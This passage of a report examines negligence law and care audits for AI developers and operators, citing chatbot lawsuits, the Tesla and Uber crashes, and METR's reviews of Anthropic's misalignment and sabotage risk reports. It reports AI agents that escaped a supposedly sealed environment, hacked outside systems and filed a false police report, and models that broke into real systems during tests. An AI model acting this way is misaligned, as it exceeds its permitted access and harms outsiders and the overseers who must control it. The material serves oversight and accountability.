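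OpenAI's argument that it could not have known is weaker once somebody has told it about a particular user. In April 2026 a woman sued because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked temporarily, but did not rule on negligence (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, as soon as it heard about the situation, while her lawyer says it had refused to act for months. If the lawyer is right, the burden of taking this precaution was tiny, since OpenAI only had to suspend one account.

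Two courts may reach different conclusions about the same conversations between Stein-Erik Soelberg and OpenAI's chatbot. Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The state case is mainly about her death and the federal one about his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Both courts could decide that OpenAI was careless but disagree about whether it should have foreseen harm to Soelberg, to his mother or to both.

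### Did OpenAI tell the truth about safety?

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, as Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). A company that took reasonable care can still lose on such a charge if it promised more than it delivered, while a careless company that made no promises might win.

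The states also make allegations that bear directly on whether OpenAI took reasonable care. They say that it hurried from one release to the next with too little safety testing, that users could easily get around some of its safeguards, and that whistleblowers had given it reason to know of the dangers. If the states obtain internal test results to prove deception, injured people could use the same documents to show what OpenAI knew and when.

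Florida sued OpenAI first, on 1 June, and its complaint includes counts of negligence and gross negligence. OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, and Florida asked for it to be sent back to state court. By October, Bernard and Hendrix counted Florida among nine state courts due to consider similar claims.

### How a jury divided the blame for a crash

The clearest verdict on an AI developer so far concerns a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to pay attention. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend were standing next to it, and the crash killed her and badly injured him.

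The plaintiffs said Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to check that they were watching, and exaggerated what it could do. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator overrode the car's automatic speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, made Tesla responsible for about $42.6 million of that, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

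A developer can therefore be held responsible even if the operator was more careless. Better driver monitoring should have reduced the risk of McGee's inattention, so the jury could blame him for looking away and also blame Tesla for making that too easy.

The percentages don't measure how far each side fell below the standard of care. The jury found Tesla liable for defective design and failure to warn, which are product claims that don't require proof of negligence. The punitive damages are better evidence about Tesla's conduct, because Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. But nobody outside the jury knows which precautions would have satisfied it. The jurors might have accepted a camera that tracked the driver's eyes, or they might also have required Tesla to block Autopilot on that road.

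### Operators answer for their chatbots

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline did not give this discount after travel, and it refused to refund him. When he went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, Air Canada denied that it was liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument.

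The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. The chatbot had linked to another page of the airline's website that gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal said very little about what reasonable care would have involved. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so nobody examined how often the airline tested the answers or whether anyone had reported the error before. An operator with good records of testing and error reports might have done better, at least if the mistake was rare and the operator had corrected earlier ones promptly.

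### Can a doctor overrule a more accurate machine?

Moffatt relied on a machine's wrong answer, but a lawsuit may also arise when a doctor rejects a correct one. Suppose the sepsis hospital now has a better model, which correctly judges whether a patient has sepsis in 920 cases out of 1,000, while the hospital's doctors are right in 880. If a doctor ignores an alert and the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer will argue that the doctor should have trusted the model because it is more accurate.

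She isn't automatically negligent, though, because the model can be more accurate overall and still be wrong about the patient in front of her. Suppose the doctors and the model disagree about 120 of the 1,000 patients. One of them must be right each time, and the model has 40 more correct answers, so it is right in 80 cases and the doctors in 40. A doctor who always deferred to the model would correct 80 mistakes and make 40 new ones. If she can recognise even some of those 40 cases and defers in the rest, she will do better than the model alone. She might know, for example, that the patient's fast pulse comes from a drug that the model cannot see in the record.

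Reasonable care therefore depends on how the doctor reached her decision. A doctor who read the alert, examined the patient and had a sound reason to disagree may have been careful even if she was wrong. One who dismissed every alert unread would be much like the tug masters without working radios. A doctor can also be careless if she follows the model despite obvious signs that it is wrong. Under customary care, she can also rely on what other competent doctors do. This protects her while few of them use such models, but may count against her once most do.

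Jurors may judge a doctor more harshly for disagreeing with an AI system that turned out to be right. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and about 73% did when an AI system had detected the bleed. When participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, roughly half sided with the patient. They read short summaries rather than sitting through a trial, but the result suggests that hospitals should keep records of the AI system's errors as well as the doctor's.

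### Humans who are there to take the blame

Some overseers have little real chance to correct the system they oversee. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the overseer absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the main cause, but they also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash and never recognised her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to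 account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

Vasquez was careless. But Uber had given her a job that most people do badly, because a driver with nothing to do for hours is likely to stop paying attention. Overseers are also easy to blame. Vasquez was present, had the power to intervene and appears on the video, but investigators have to go through a company's records to find out who chose the detection software or decided how to staff the cars.

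Suppose the sepsis hospital made a nurse approve 400 of the model's recommendations in an eight-hour shift, which would give her 72 seconds for each if she took no breaks. If she approved a bad one, a checkbox audit would find the human signature the law required, and the hospital could say that she had made the final decision. An auditor judging care would ask whether anyone could have done that job properly, and whether she had the information and the authority to stop the system. If not, the main breach would be the hospital's decision to rely on her.

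### Agents that go beyond their instructions

AI agents carry out whole tasks rather than only giving single answers, so they can do things nobody asked for. Four nonprofit organisations filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) in San Francisco in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to the complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment in July 2026, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI did not notice for days. The complaint also describes unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

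If one of the victims sued for negligence, the developer might argue that it never told its agents to do this. That would not be enough if the developer could have foreseen harm of that general kind. A company testing agents on hacking tasks can foresee that one of them might attack a computer outside the test, even if it could not have guessed which computer. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's exception for acts that nobody could have foreseen will therefore be narrow for this kind of behaviour. Each incident that companies publish narrows it further, so an escape that might have surprised a careful developer in June 2026 would be hard to call unforeseeable by October.

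The nonprofits sued under California's unfair competition law, so the court may never have to decide whether the companies took reasonable care. The nonprofits argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. In a negligence case, that argument could hurt the plaintiffs. It would show that the harm was foreseeable, but a defendant is negligent only if it failed to take a reasonable precaution, and the companies could reply that none would have worked. The lawyer Hawthorne raises the same problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asking whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

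Suppose a developer has taken every worthwhile precaution before a test, and there is still a 1% chance that its agents will do $40 million of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $400,000. Another safeguard would cost $1 million and halve the chance. It would reduce the expected loss by only $200,000, so under the Hand formula the developer may leave it out. If the agents then escape and do the damage, the outsiders bear the whole $40 million, whereas strict liability would make the developer pay. A court could also decide that the developer should not have run the test, but only if the test was worth less than the risk it created, and judges seldom examine that. Their reluctance matters less when a basic precaution was missing. For example, constant monitoring might not have prevented the July escape, but it could have shortened it by days.

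State officials are also starting to look at how developers test their agents. Iowa's October suit is the only one of the eight with a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Operators also have to consider what harm is foreseeable. A clinic might use an agent to collect overdue laboratory results and tell it not to enter other organisations' systems without permission. If a laboratory didn't reply, the agent might guess a password and download the results along with hundreds of other patients' records. An employer can be liable for an employee who disobeys orders while doing her job, but an agent isn't an employee in law, so the laboratory would probably have to show that the clinic itself was careless. The written instruction would help the clinic only a little, because by late 2026 a careful operator would have known that agents sometimes ignore instructions and could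 have limited the agent's access so that it couldn't try passwords.

### What no court had decided

By early December 2026, none of the suits against chatbot developers described here had reached a verdict. Judge Conway found that releasing a chatbot can create a duty of care, but she did not have to say what the duty requires, and a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges. Courts had also not settled whether a chatbot is a product. If higher courts decide that it is, injured people may be able to rely on strict liability, and juries will less often decide what a careful developer would have done. If courts instead accept OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, negligence, and with it the standard of care, would become more important.

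These cases also left open how much weight a jury should give to the industry's own practice, whether developers deserve any of the deference that doctors get, and whether somebody should read a conversation after the tenth warning about suicide. No court had decided how long a developer should test a model before release, how soon it has to correct a dangerous behavior such as flattery, or how far it must go to find out whether a user is a child.

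## How would an auditor test developers and operators against a standard of care?

An auditor who judges care today has no court verdicts to follow, so they have to work out what a careful firm would have done in each case. Hospitals have judged their own doctors in a similar way for decades. When a patient dies unexpectedly, many American hospitals send the file to a peer review committee, which decides whether a competent colleague would have acted as the doctor did.

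Hospital staff usually choose cases for review by looking for warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre. A doctor from the same specialty who had no part in the treatment reads the file and writes a provisional opinion. The doctor under review can respond to it before the committee grades the care. Good committees also separate the doctor's mistakes from the hospital's, such as late laboratory results.

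Peer reviewers are easily swayed by how a case turned out. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney reported an experiment in which 112 anaesthetists judged the care in 21 cases. The researchers had written two versions of each case, with identical care but temporary harm in one and permanent harm in the other. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. An auditor can reduce this bias by giving reviewers the file without the outcome.

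### Seven steps from a decision to a finding

A care audit of an AI system could follow the procedure below, which combines hospital peer review, the way courts judge negligence, and research on AI audits. No regulator has adopted all of it.

1. Fix the date of each decision. The court in *Fillingane* was wary of later evidence about what people knew, and an auditor should be too.
2. List the harms that a careful firm could have foreseen on that date, including any it preferred not to look into. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance.
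3. Find out what comparable firms did, and what research had shown to be feasible. *The T.J. Hooper* makes the research necessary, because a whole trade can lag behind.
4. Weigh the burden of each precaution against the risk it would have removed, as in the Hand formula. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, describe a risk-based approach in which auditors also do more work on the more dangerous systems.
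5. Compare the worthwhile precautions with what the firm did. Ema and colleagues distinguish audits of an AI system from audits of the organisation's internal controls. A care audit needs both.
6. Assign responsibility to whoever could have taken the missing precaution. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators stay liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate, so an auditor should not stop at the last person who misused a system.
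7. Record the reasons and any dissent. Kierans and colleagues want firms to document their risk trade-offs and the rationale for them. An auditor's own judgements need the same record, or nobody can challenge them.

This procedure starts with a decision and a date, unlike the six fiduciary steps, which start with whose interests a system serves. A developer may make hundreds of decisions a year, so the auditor also has to choose which to examine. Warning signs help with that choice too, such as a customer complaint, a change in the data a model receives, an earlier release date or an engineer's objection that a manager overruled.

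Warning signs miss carelessness that left no trace, so the auditor should add some decisions at random. Suppose 25 of 600 decisions show a warning sign, and 5% of the other 575 were careless. A random sample of 25 from those 575 has a chance of about

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

of including at least one careless decision. That is useful, but it also means that more than a quarter of such audits would find none of them.

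### An alert that fails half its patients

Northgate, another invented hospital, treats 2,000 cases of sepsis a year. In January 2025 it tested an alert system on its own patients and found that it caught 80% of cases, a rate at which it would miss 400 a year. In July 2025 a cancer centre moved into Northgate and general surgery moved out. The number of sepsis cases stayed the same, but half were now in cancer patients. Cancer treatment often lowers the white blood cell count and can mask a fever, and the system relies on both signs. It still caught 80% of cases in other patients but only 30% in those with cancer, or 55% overall. Over the next year it missed 900 cases, 500 more than before. Doctors and nurses found many of these themselves, though often later than the system would have.

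An auditor visits in July 2026. The developer has a valid certificate, Northgate has filed every document on its list, and no rule requires anyone to retest the system. Both firms therefore meet every requirement of a checkbox audit and pass it.

A care auditor looks at what Northgate's managers decided in July 2025. The managers had approved the move, so they knew their patients were about to change. They did not know the system worked badly for cancer patients, but they had reason to suspect that a change this large could affect it. Ema and colleagues had warned two years earlier that AI services need monitoring in operation and can become inaccurate without proper management. The auditor also asks six comparable hospitals what they do, and four say they retest after a big change in their patients.

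Northgate sees about 38 sepsis cases a week, so it could have collected 100 in under three weeks. About 95% of the time, a system that catches 80% of cases on average will catch 72 to 88 out of 100, and one that catches 55% will catch 45 to 65. These ranges don't overlap, so 100 cases would have been enough to show a drop this large.

The auditor then estimates what a retest was worth, using only what people could have known in July 2025:

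- Checking 100 records at an hour each, for $100 an hour, costs $10,000.
- A careful manager might have put the chance of a serious drop at one in ten.
- If the test showed a drop, extra screening of cancer patients would cost $200,000 a year and find half of the 500 additional missed cases.
- One missed case in 50 leads to a death or lasting injury that earlier treatment would have prevented, so the screening would prevent five a year.

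Retesting would have cost Northgate an expected $30,000, which is $10,000 for the test plus a one-in-ten chance of spending $200,000. Northgate could expect this to prevent an average of 0.5 deaths or lasting injuries in the first year, at $60,000 for each one prevented. If the chance of a drop had been only one in a hundred, the cost would have been $240,000 for each. Retesting was worthwhile either way. The auditor concludes that Northgate fell below the standard of care from about the end of August 2025, by which time it could have had the results.

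Hindsight may still have influenced the auditor. To check, she can give other reviewers Northgate's file as it stood in July 2025, mixed with files from hospitals whose systems kept working after similar changes. If the reviewers say all of these hospitals should have retested, the finding probably doesn't depend on hindsight.

The developer could not see Northgate's patients change, so the auditor doesn't blame it for failing to retest there. But the developer's 2024 test records include 60 cancer patients with sepsis, and the system caught only 20 of them. A system that caught 80% of such patients would almost never do so badly. The developer published only the overall figure. With almost no effort, it could have added a sentence to the instructions telling Northgate which patients to check. The developer was careless when it sold the system without this warning, and again in November 2025,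 when its support team closed another hospital's report of missed cases on a cancer ward as a routine query.

Suppose instead that nobody could have known the system would get worse. No cancer centre arrives, the developer's records show no weak group, and Northgate tests the system every three months. In May 2026, shortly after a test, a new strain of bacteria starts to cause sepsis with few of the usual signs. Nobody records this change in the patients, and the system's detection rate falls to 55%. By July it has missed about 80 more patients than it would have at the old rate.

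| | Checkbox audit | Care audit, cancer centre | Care audit, new strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Pass | Breach: no retest after its patients changed | No breach |
| Developer | Pass | Breach: no warning about cancer patients, and a complaint ignored | No breach |

Patients are missed at the same rate in both versions, but only the cancer centre version involves carelessness. In the new strain version, the auditor would still ask whether testing every three months was often enough, and whether any nurse had reported a drop in alerts. The finding of no breach covers only the period before the audit. Once the two firms have read the report, they know about the problem and will be in breach if they do nothing in August.

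### Comparing one system with another

Northgate catches 55% of its sepsis cases, while a neighbouring hospital with the same alert system catches 75%. The figures differ only because the hospitals treat different people. Cancer patients account for a tenth of the neighbour's sepsis cases, a smaller share than at Northgate. An auditor who compares the hospitals group by group will find that both catch 30% of cases in cancer patients and 80% in other patients, so Northgate's lower overall figure isn't evidence of bad management.

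A rival product is a better test of what the developer could have done. Suppose a rival on sale in July 2025 caught 60% of cancer patients and 80% of others. At Northgate it would have caught 1,400 cases a year and missed 600, 300 fewer than the hospital's system misses. That would show a better system was feasible, but the auditor would still have to check the rival's false alarms, because any system can catch more cases by raising more alerts.

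Developers of the most advanced models are harder to compare because each company largely designs and runs its own tests. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), describes a pilot exercise to assess the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. But comparing the four companies would not reveal a weakness they all shared.

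In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), an evaluator at METR, argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "auditing" AI companies. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and the companies' claims are mostly too vague to confirm or disprove. Competitors also face legal and social obstacles to exchanging details in private, and they learn about each other mainly from published reports, which seldom contain enough detail to copy a method and see whether it works.

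This makes the third of the seven steps difficult for the risks Cotra has in mind, because an auditor can't easily find out what careful competitors do. This difficulty matters less for a system like Northgate's, where doctors eventually learn which patients had sepsis and anyone with the records can score the alerts.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest thing to a care audit of a leading AI developer. The reviewers have no fixed list of requirements and judge whether the company's reasoning is sound. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case into numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they have hidden, and that severe, undiscovered misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers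 did not intend. The report also lists weaknesses in its own case, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

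This was a judgement about risk, which is related to care but distinct from it. A company whose models can't yet do much damage may pose little risk whether or not it is careful. A care auditor would ask whether a competent developer would have been content to rely on the models' limits in July, and what it would have prepared for when those limits disappeared.

An earlier review shows why the date matters. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which had a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the original evidence alone, but agreed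 because of what emerged later, including its own tests of the model.

An auditor following the seven steps would ask whether Anthropic's decisions in February were justified based only on what it knew at the time. The auditor could properly use later evidence to judge whether a model is dangerous, but using it to judge care would give the company credit for facts it didn't have.

### Access, and what the public doesn't see

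The October reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". METR has received more material for other reviews. Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

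Even with limited access in October, the reviewers saw examples in the internal report that had been left out of the public version. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check that opinion because they can't read the examples.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing, and that they made minor changes after its comments but changed none of their conclusions. A veto can still affect what people read. Reviewers may soften a draft to avoid a dispute, and the public can't tell how many reviews were never published.

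In mid-October, Anthropic announced better terms for six METR staff. Anthropic can no longer veto what these evaluators publish, but it can still remove confidential information. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that the arrangement raised questions about independence and transparency.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, drew on extensive private data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. It allowed METR to disclose the removal and to describe much of the missing evidence in general terms. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about what it meant.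 A second opinion would have been most useful for this kind of evidence, but outsiders could not give one without seeing it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it says the models had plausibly already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Determining which organisation was right about the threshold would require the private data.

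Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions and see which evaluators are competent. Hospital peer review relies instead on confidentiality. Most American states keep its records out of malpractice suits, in the hope that doctors will speak frankly about each other's mistakes. This may well improve care, but an injured patient can't find out what the review committee thought. AI auditors could take a middle course by publishing their reasoning, stating what the company removed, and giving the full version to a regulator.

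Preparing for an audit can also expose problems before the auditor has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and disclosed three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), while assembling material for METR, the company came across a fourth incident in transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million, and found no other incidents as serious.

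All four incidents happened in tests that an outside partner had built. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. An auditor applying a standard of care would ask who was supposed to check the connection, and whether Anthropic could easily have checked it itself. She would also ask whether a careful company would have found the missing transcripts in July. A full search takes time, and Anthropic says it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

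### Who can afford to criticise the company?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify many of these evaluators, since an accountant shouldn't audit people she has lived with or dated.

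Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have more authority. A bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes their findings, and a regulator can order the bank to change. METR can publish and can refuse to continue, but Anthropic doesn't have to follow its recommendations.

Working unpaid does little to make an auditor independent if it depends on the company for access and wants to be invited back. METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement, so money mattered less than in ordinary audits, where companies pay the accountants who examine their books. But Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

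In its published opinions, METR agreed with the company's main conclusion in May, October and November, but harshly criticised the evidence in the first two. Readers would expect this from an honest evaluator if the risk really was low, but they might also expect it from one who was willing to criticise methods but reluctant to call a friend's company dangerous. As Cotra recognises, they would need the underlying evidence to tell which explanation is right.

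People outside the field are unlikely to understand the evidence, and competitors have a stake in the outcome. In the 1980s an Oregon surgeon, Timothy Patrick, sued competing doctors who had used a hospital's peer review process against him. A jury awarded him damages, and in 1988 the US Supreme Court rejected the doctors' claim that state supervision of the process protected them. An engineer from a competing AI company might understand a developer's tests better than anyone else, but she shouldn't judge them.

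A legislature could remove much of the auditor's dependence on the company by having a regulator choose the auditor, set the fee and guarantee access for several years. Friendships between auditors and company staff would be harder to deal with. In a field with few experts, a strict ban on social ties might exclude everyone who is qualified. An audit team could therefore include people from medicine or aviation who know how to investigate accidents and have no friends at the company. They would need help with the technical evidence, but they could still ask, for example, why nobody had read a log.

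### When the reviewers disagree

Doctors who review the same file often reach different conclusions. In 1992 Ronald Goldman went through the published research on peer assessments of medical care and found that agreement was only slightly better than chance. The raw numbers can hide this. Suppose two reviewers each examine 100 decisions and each find 10 of them careless, but they pick the same decision only five times. They agree on 90 out of 100, counting the 85 that neither criticised. Two people who each picked 10 at random would agree on about 82. A common measure called kappa shows how much of the possible improvement on chance they achieved:

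(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

The reviewers criticised 15 decisions between them but agreed on only five. A firm could reasonably complain that its result depended on which reviewer it got.

Several reviewers are therefore better than one, and each should write down an opinion before hearing the others. Otherwise some may defer to a confident senior colleague without really agreeing. The auditor can then find out whether a disagreement is about the facts or about how to weigh cost against risk. If two experts disagree about whether Northgate's system could have failed for cancer patients, they can look at the 60 cases in the developer's records. If they agree on the facts but one thinks testing every three months was enough and the other wants it monthly, they are weighing cost against risk differently, and more data may not help.

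Disagreements about the leading AI models often concern facts that are hard to establish. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how likely the company's alignment assessment was to detect a misaligned model. One way to find out is to train some models to misbehave and count how many the assessment catches. If it caught 14 out of 20, both sides would have a number to discuss, though a model that became misaligned by accident might be harder to catch than one trained for the test.

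When reviewers still disagree, the choice of standard affects the result. A firm can pass with the support of a respected minority under customary care, but not under reasonable care. Either way, the report should say how the reviewers divided and why. In March and May, after Anthropic planned changes to its reports, METR published both its original and updated reviews and explained how they differed, so readers could see what the company had changed after criticism.

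### Can anyone sue the auditor?

Suppose an auditor gives Northgate a good report in September 2025 without looking at the alert data, and a cancer patient whose sepsis the system missed dies in October. The hospital could sue the auditor for breach of contract, but the patient's family has no contract with the auditor. Ema and colleagues include legal responsibility among the requirements for AI auditors, along with expertise, independence and a suitable organisation. They also warn that people may expect more assurance from an AI audit than it can give.

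Courts have long been reluctant to let outsiders sue auditors over lost money. In Ultramares Corp. v. Touche (1931), a lender had relied on a rubber importer's balance sheet, which the importer's accountants had certified. The importer turned out to be insolvent. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, of New York's highest court, refused to hold the accountants liable to the lender for negligence alone, because he feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He thought they could still be liable for fraud, and that a grossly careless audit could be evidence of it.

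Outsiders have a stronger claim when they suffer bodily injury. In Hanberry v. Hearst Corp (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal, and a California appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for carelessly endorsing them. American courts also often hold people liable for carelessly performing a service meant to protect others, particularly when somebody relied on it. The family would have a fairly good argument if Northgate had cancelled its own retest because the auditor was coming, but a weaker one if the audit had changed nothing.

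An auditor who worries about lawsuits may prefer a checklist, because it is easier to prove that she completed one than that her judgement was sound. But following professional rules doesn't always protect an auditor. In United States v. Simon (1969), the government prosecuted three accountants over the accounts of a vending machine company whose president had been using its money for himself. Eight expert accountants testified that the disclosures met accepted professional standards. The Second Circuit still upheld the convictions, because the jury was entitled to ask whether the accounts as a whole gave a fair picture.

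Legislators who want auditors to use their judgement could protect them from lawsuits over honest mistakes. Congress did this for hospital peer reviewers in 1986. The Health Care Quality Improvement Act generally shields them from damages if they made a reasonable effort to get the facts, gave the doctor a fair hearing and reasonably believed that their action would improve care. A similar law would protect an auditor who studied Northgate's alert data and wrongly decided that a retest could wait, but not one who never asked for the data.

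## Which approach has reduced harm where it has been tried?

Congress protected hospital peer reviewers because it expected their judgements to make patients safer, but researchers have rarely tested such expectations. Nobody has randomly assigned AI firms to a checklist or a standard of care and measured the resulting harm. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, which has long used both approaches. For AI, the fullest record of a checkbox law in practice comes from New York City, and it covers what employers published, not whether anyone was treated more fairly.

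### Few careless injuries become claims

In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, reviewers read the records of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. According to *Incidence of adverse events and negligence in hospitalized patients*, treatment injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays, and the reviewers blamed negligence for 27.6% of those injuries, or about one negligent injury per hundred stays.

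Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, matched these records with malpractice claims from across the state. Of 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight had filed a claim. The rate was 1.5% when weighted to represent all the state's patients (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%). Most of the 51 claims in the sample were about events that the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries.

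Doctors who review the same file often disagree, so some of the 280 cases may not have been negligent. But even if the reviewers were wrong about half of them, and all eight claims came from the other half, fewer than 6% of negligently injured patients would have filed a claim. Some of the claims that looked baseless may also have rested on facts missing from the hospital record.

Lawsuits are therefore a poor way to find careless doctors, and they may be worse at finding careless AI firms. A patient at least knows that she is ill, but a woman whose job application was rejected by software usually doesn't know that software was involved, or that it would have accepted a similar man. The Harvard reviewers found the injuries by reading a random sample of records, whether or not anyone had complained, and an auditor can sample an AI system's decisions in the same way.

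### When states raised the standard

Many American states used to judge doctors by the customs of their own area. Over the twentieth century most of them switched to a national standard, at different times, which lets researchers compare states that had switched with states that had not. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, estimated that the switch closed 30–50% of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and tests and the national rate. County surgery rates moved the same way, especially in rural counties, as Frakes and colleagues (2015) found in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*

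Doctors who move towards the national average may be doing more operations without giving better care. Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, therefore measured the quality of care, using hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. They compared the switch to national standards with another common reform, a cap on damages for losses such as pain and suffering. A cap reduces the damages for negligence without changing the standard of care, while a national standard changes the care the law requires and raises it in states where care is worse than average.

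The table gives the estimated change in each problem after each reform. A minus sign means that patients did better.

| Problem | After a damage cap | After a national standard, in states that began worse than average | The same, with more controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | −7.6% | −9.0% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | +0.3% | −47.4% | −22.3% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | −12.6% | −28.6% |
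| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | −40.3% | −42.0% |

None of the figures for caps is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the confidence intervals rule out increases of more than about 7%. The improvements after states adopted national standards are much larger. In states that began with better care than average, the new standard arguably required less of doctors than the old one. Delivery complications there rose by about 11% and hospital deaths by about 5%, but the other measures improved slightly.

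States with unusually bad figures tend to improve regardless of the law. Frakes and Jena checked for this and found that the improvement began only after the standard changed, which makes a real effect more likely. They describe the estimates as nearly the same once they add controls, but the estimate for avoidable admissions falls by half and the estimate for injuries to mothers more than doubles, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact sizes. In the published version, *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (2016), Frakes and Jena say only that quality "may improve" when the law sets a higher standard.

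This result suggests that doctors respond more to a change in what the law expects of them than to a change in the penalty for falling short. The national standard also gave doctors in states with weaker care better doctors to copy. The result is not evidence that reasonable care works better than custom, because both the local and the national standard were forms of customary care.

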